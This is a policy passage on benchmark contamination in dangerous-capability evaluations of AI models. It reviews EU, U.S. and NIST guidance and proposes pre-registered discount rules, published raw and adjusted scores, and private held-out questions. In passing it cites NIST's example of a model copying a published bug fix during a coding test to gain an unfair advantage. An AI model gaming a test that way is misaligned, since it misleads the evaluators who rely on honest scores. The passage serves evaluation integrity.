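Governments and their institutes already tell evaluators to deal with contamination, but mostly in terms that suit ordinary benchmarks.

The European Commission's code requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate within the test and free of flaws in method. It gives "preventing use of test data in training" as one way to show this. It also requires external validity, meaning that the results are a good guide to the model's behavior outside the test. The code's glossary and its appendix on evaluations set no rule for a remembered answer that is itself harmful. They address training on test data but not training on sources that contain the hazardous knowledge, so those provisions give a developer no reason to discount a score just because the model was trained on such sources.

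CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. Developers can follow the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers avoid overlap between training and test data, and measure any that remains. The glossary defines model performance as capability and adaptability "to a new task or unseen data", which is close to generalization. A strict reading of this definition would exclude recall. But the institute also recommends judging misuse risk by comparing the model with tools that attackers already have. A recalled procedure that is hard to find elsewhere could increase that risk, even if it doesn't count as performance under the strict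 reading. Developers are left to reconcile the definition with the recommendation on misuse risk.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents, or even its format, may score higher than they would on unseen data. It recommends keeping questions or answers private and defining precisely, in advance, what the test should measure. An evaluator could choose to measure the harmful information a user can obtain, in which case recall would count. However, the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results or study uplift, and whether memorized hazardous knowledge counts as a dangerous capability depends on both.

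This guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. CAISI announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. A rule on memorized hazardous knowledge would fit naturally in one of the draft's three parts, which covers analyzing and reporting results.

The most useful official principle comes from NIST's work on models that look up solutions during a test. NIST counts this as contamination when the model uses information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can't copy a fix that hasn't been written yet, so a model that copies the published fix during a coding test has an unfair advantage. But someone misusing a model would have access to everything it remembers. By that standard, recalling real hazardous information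 is part of the danger, but recalling a test's answer key is not. NIST treats leaks into training data as a separate problem, so extending the principle to them is an inference rather than NIST's rule.

### Setting the rules before the results

A developer can prevent many of these disputes by writing down its discount rule before it tests the model. The rule should state how the developer will look for leaks, how large a drop after rewording counts as memorization, and which score it will compare with the threshold. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the rule before testing and the rule itself afterward, so that others can check that it didn't change.

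A developer should treat the same kind of claim the same way on general and hazardous benchmarks, though the discount need not be identical for every score. It should publish the raw and adjusted scores for both, with the number of questions it removed. OpenAI likewise asks evaluators to state how confirmed contamination affected their scoring.

A developer who wants to lower a hazard score should have to identify the leaked questions and show that rewording them hurts the model's performance more than rewording unleaked questions does. Otherwise, the raw score should stand until there is better evidence. This may cause some false alarms, but the developer can usually resolve them by paying for new questions.

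The burden of proof is harder to assign when a critic wants to lower an advertised score, because only the developer can search the training data. A developer who refuses to run that search, or to let someone else run it, shouldn't benefit from the critic's lack of proof. The European Commission's code partly addresses this problem for risk evaluations by recommending that evaluation teams receive relevant training data and test sets where appropriate.

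Outsiders also need the model's answer to each question. A single average would have hidden the two flaws behind the Firefox result. For hazardous questions, the developer can give the answers to vetted experts under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them. If there are too many answers to read, evaluators can use automated tools to select transcripts for people to inspect, as NIST suggests.

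Finally, outsiders should be able to write new questions and keep them from the developer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government program from July 2026 that tests models on hidden data. The program begins with quantum science, genomics and public safety video rather than weapons, but evaluators could use the same arrangement for hazardous subjects. Private questions can still leak, because the developer sees every prompt sent to its servers and can record them. The code therefore bars developers from storing or analyzing outside evaluators' inputs and outputs in ways that undermine the test, unless the evaluators expressly permit it.

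The contract should let the developer remove confidential details from the evaluators' report but not veto their scores or conclusions. If the developer insists on a veto, the evaluators should say so at the top of the report, as METR did.
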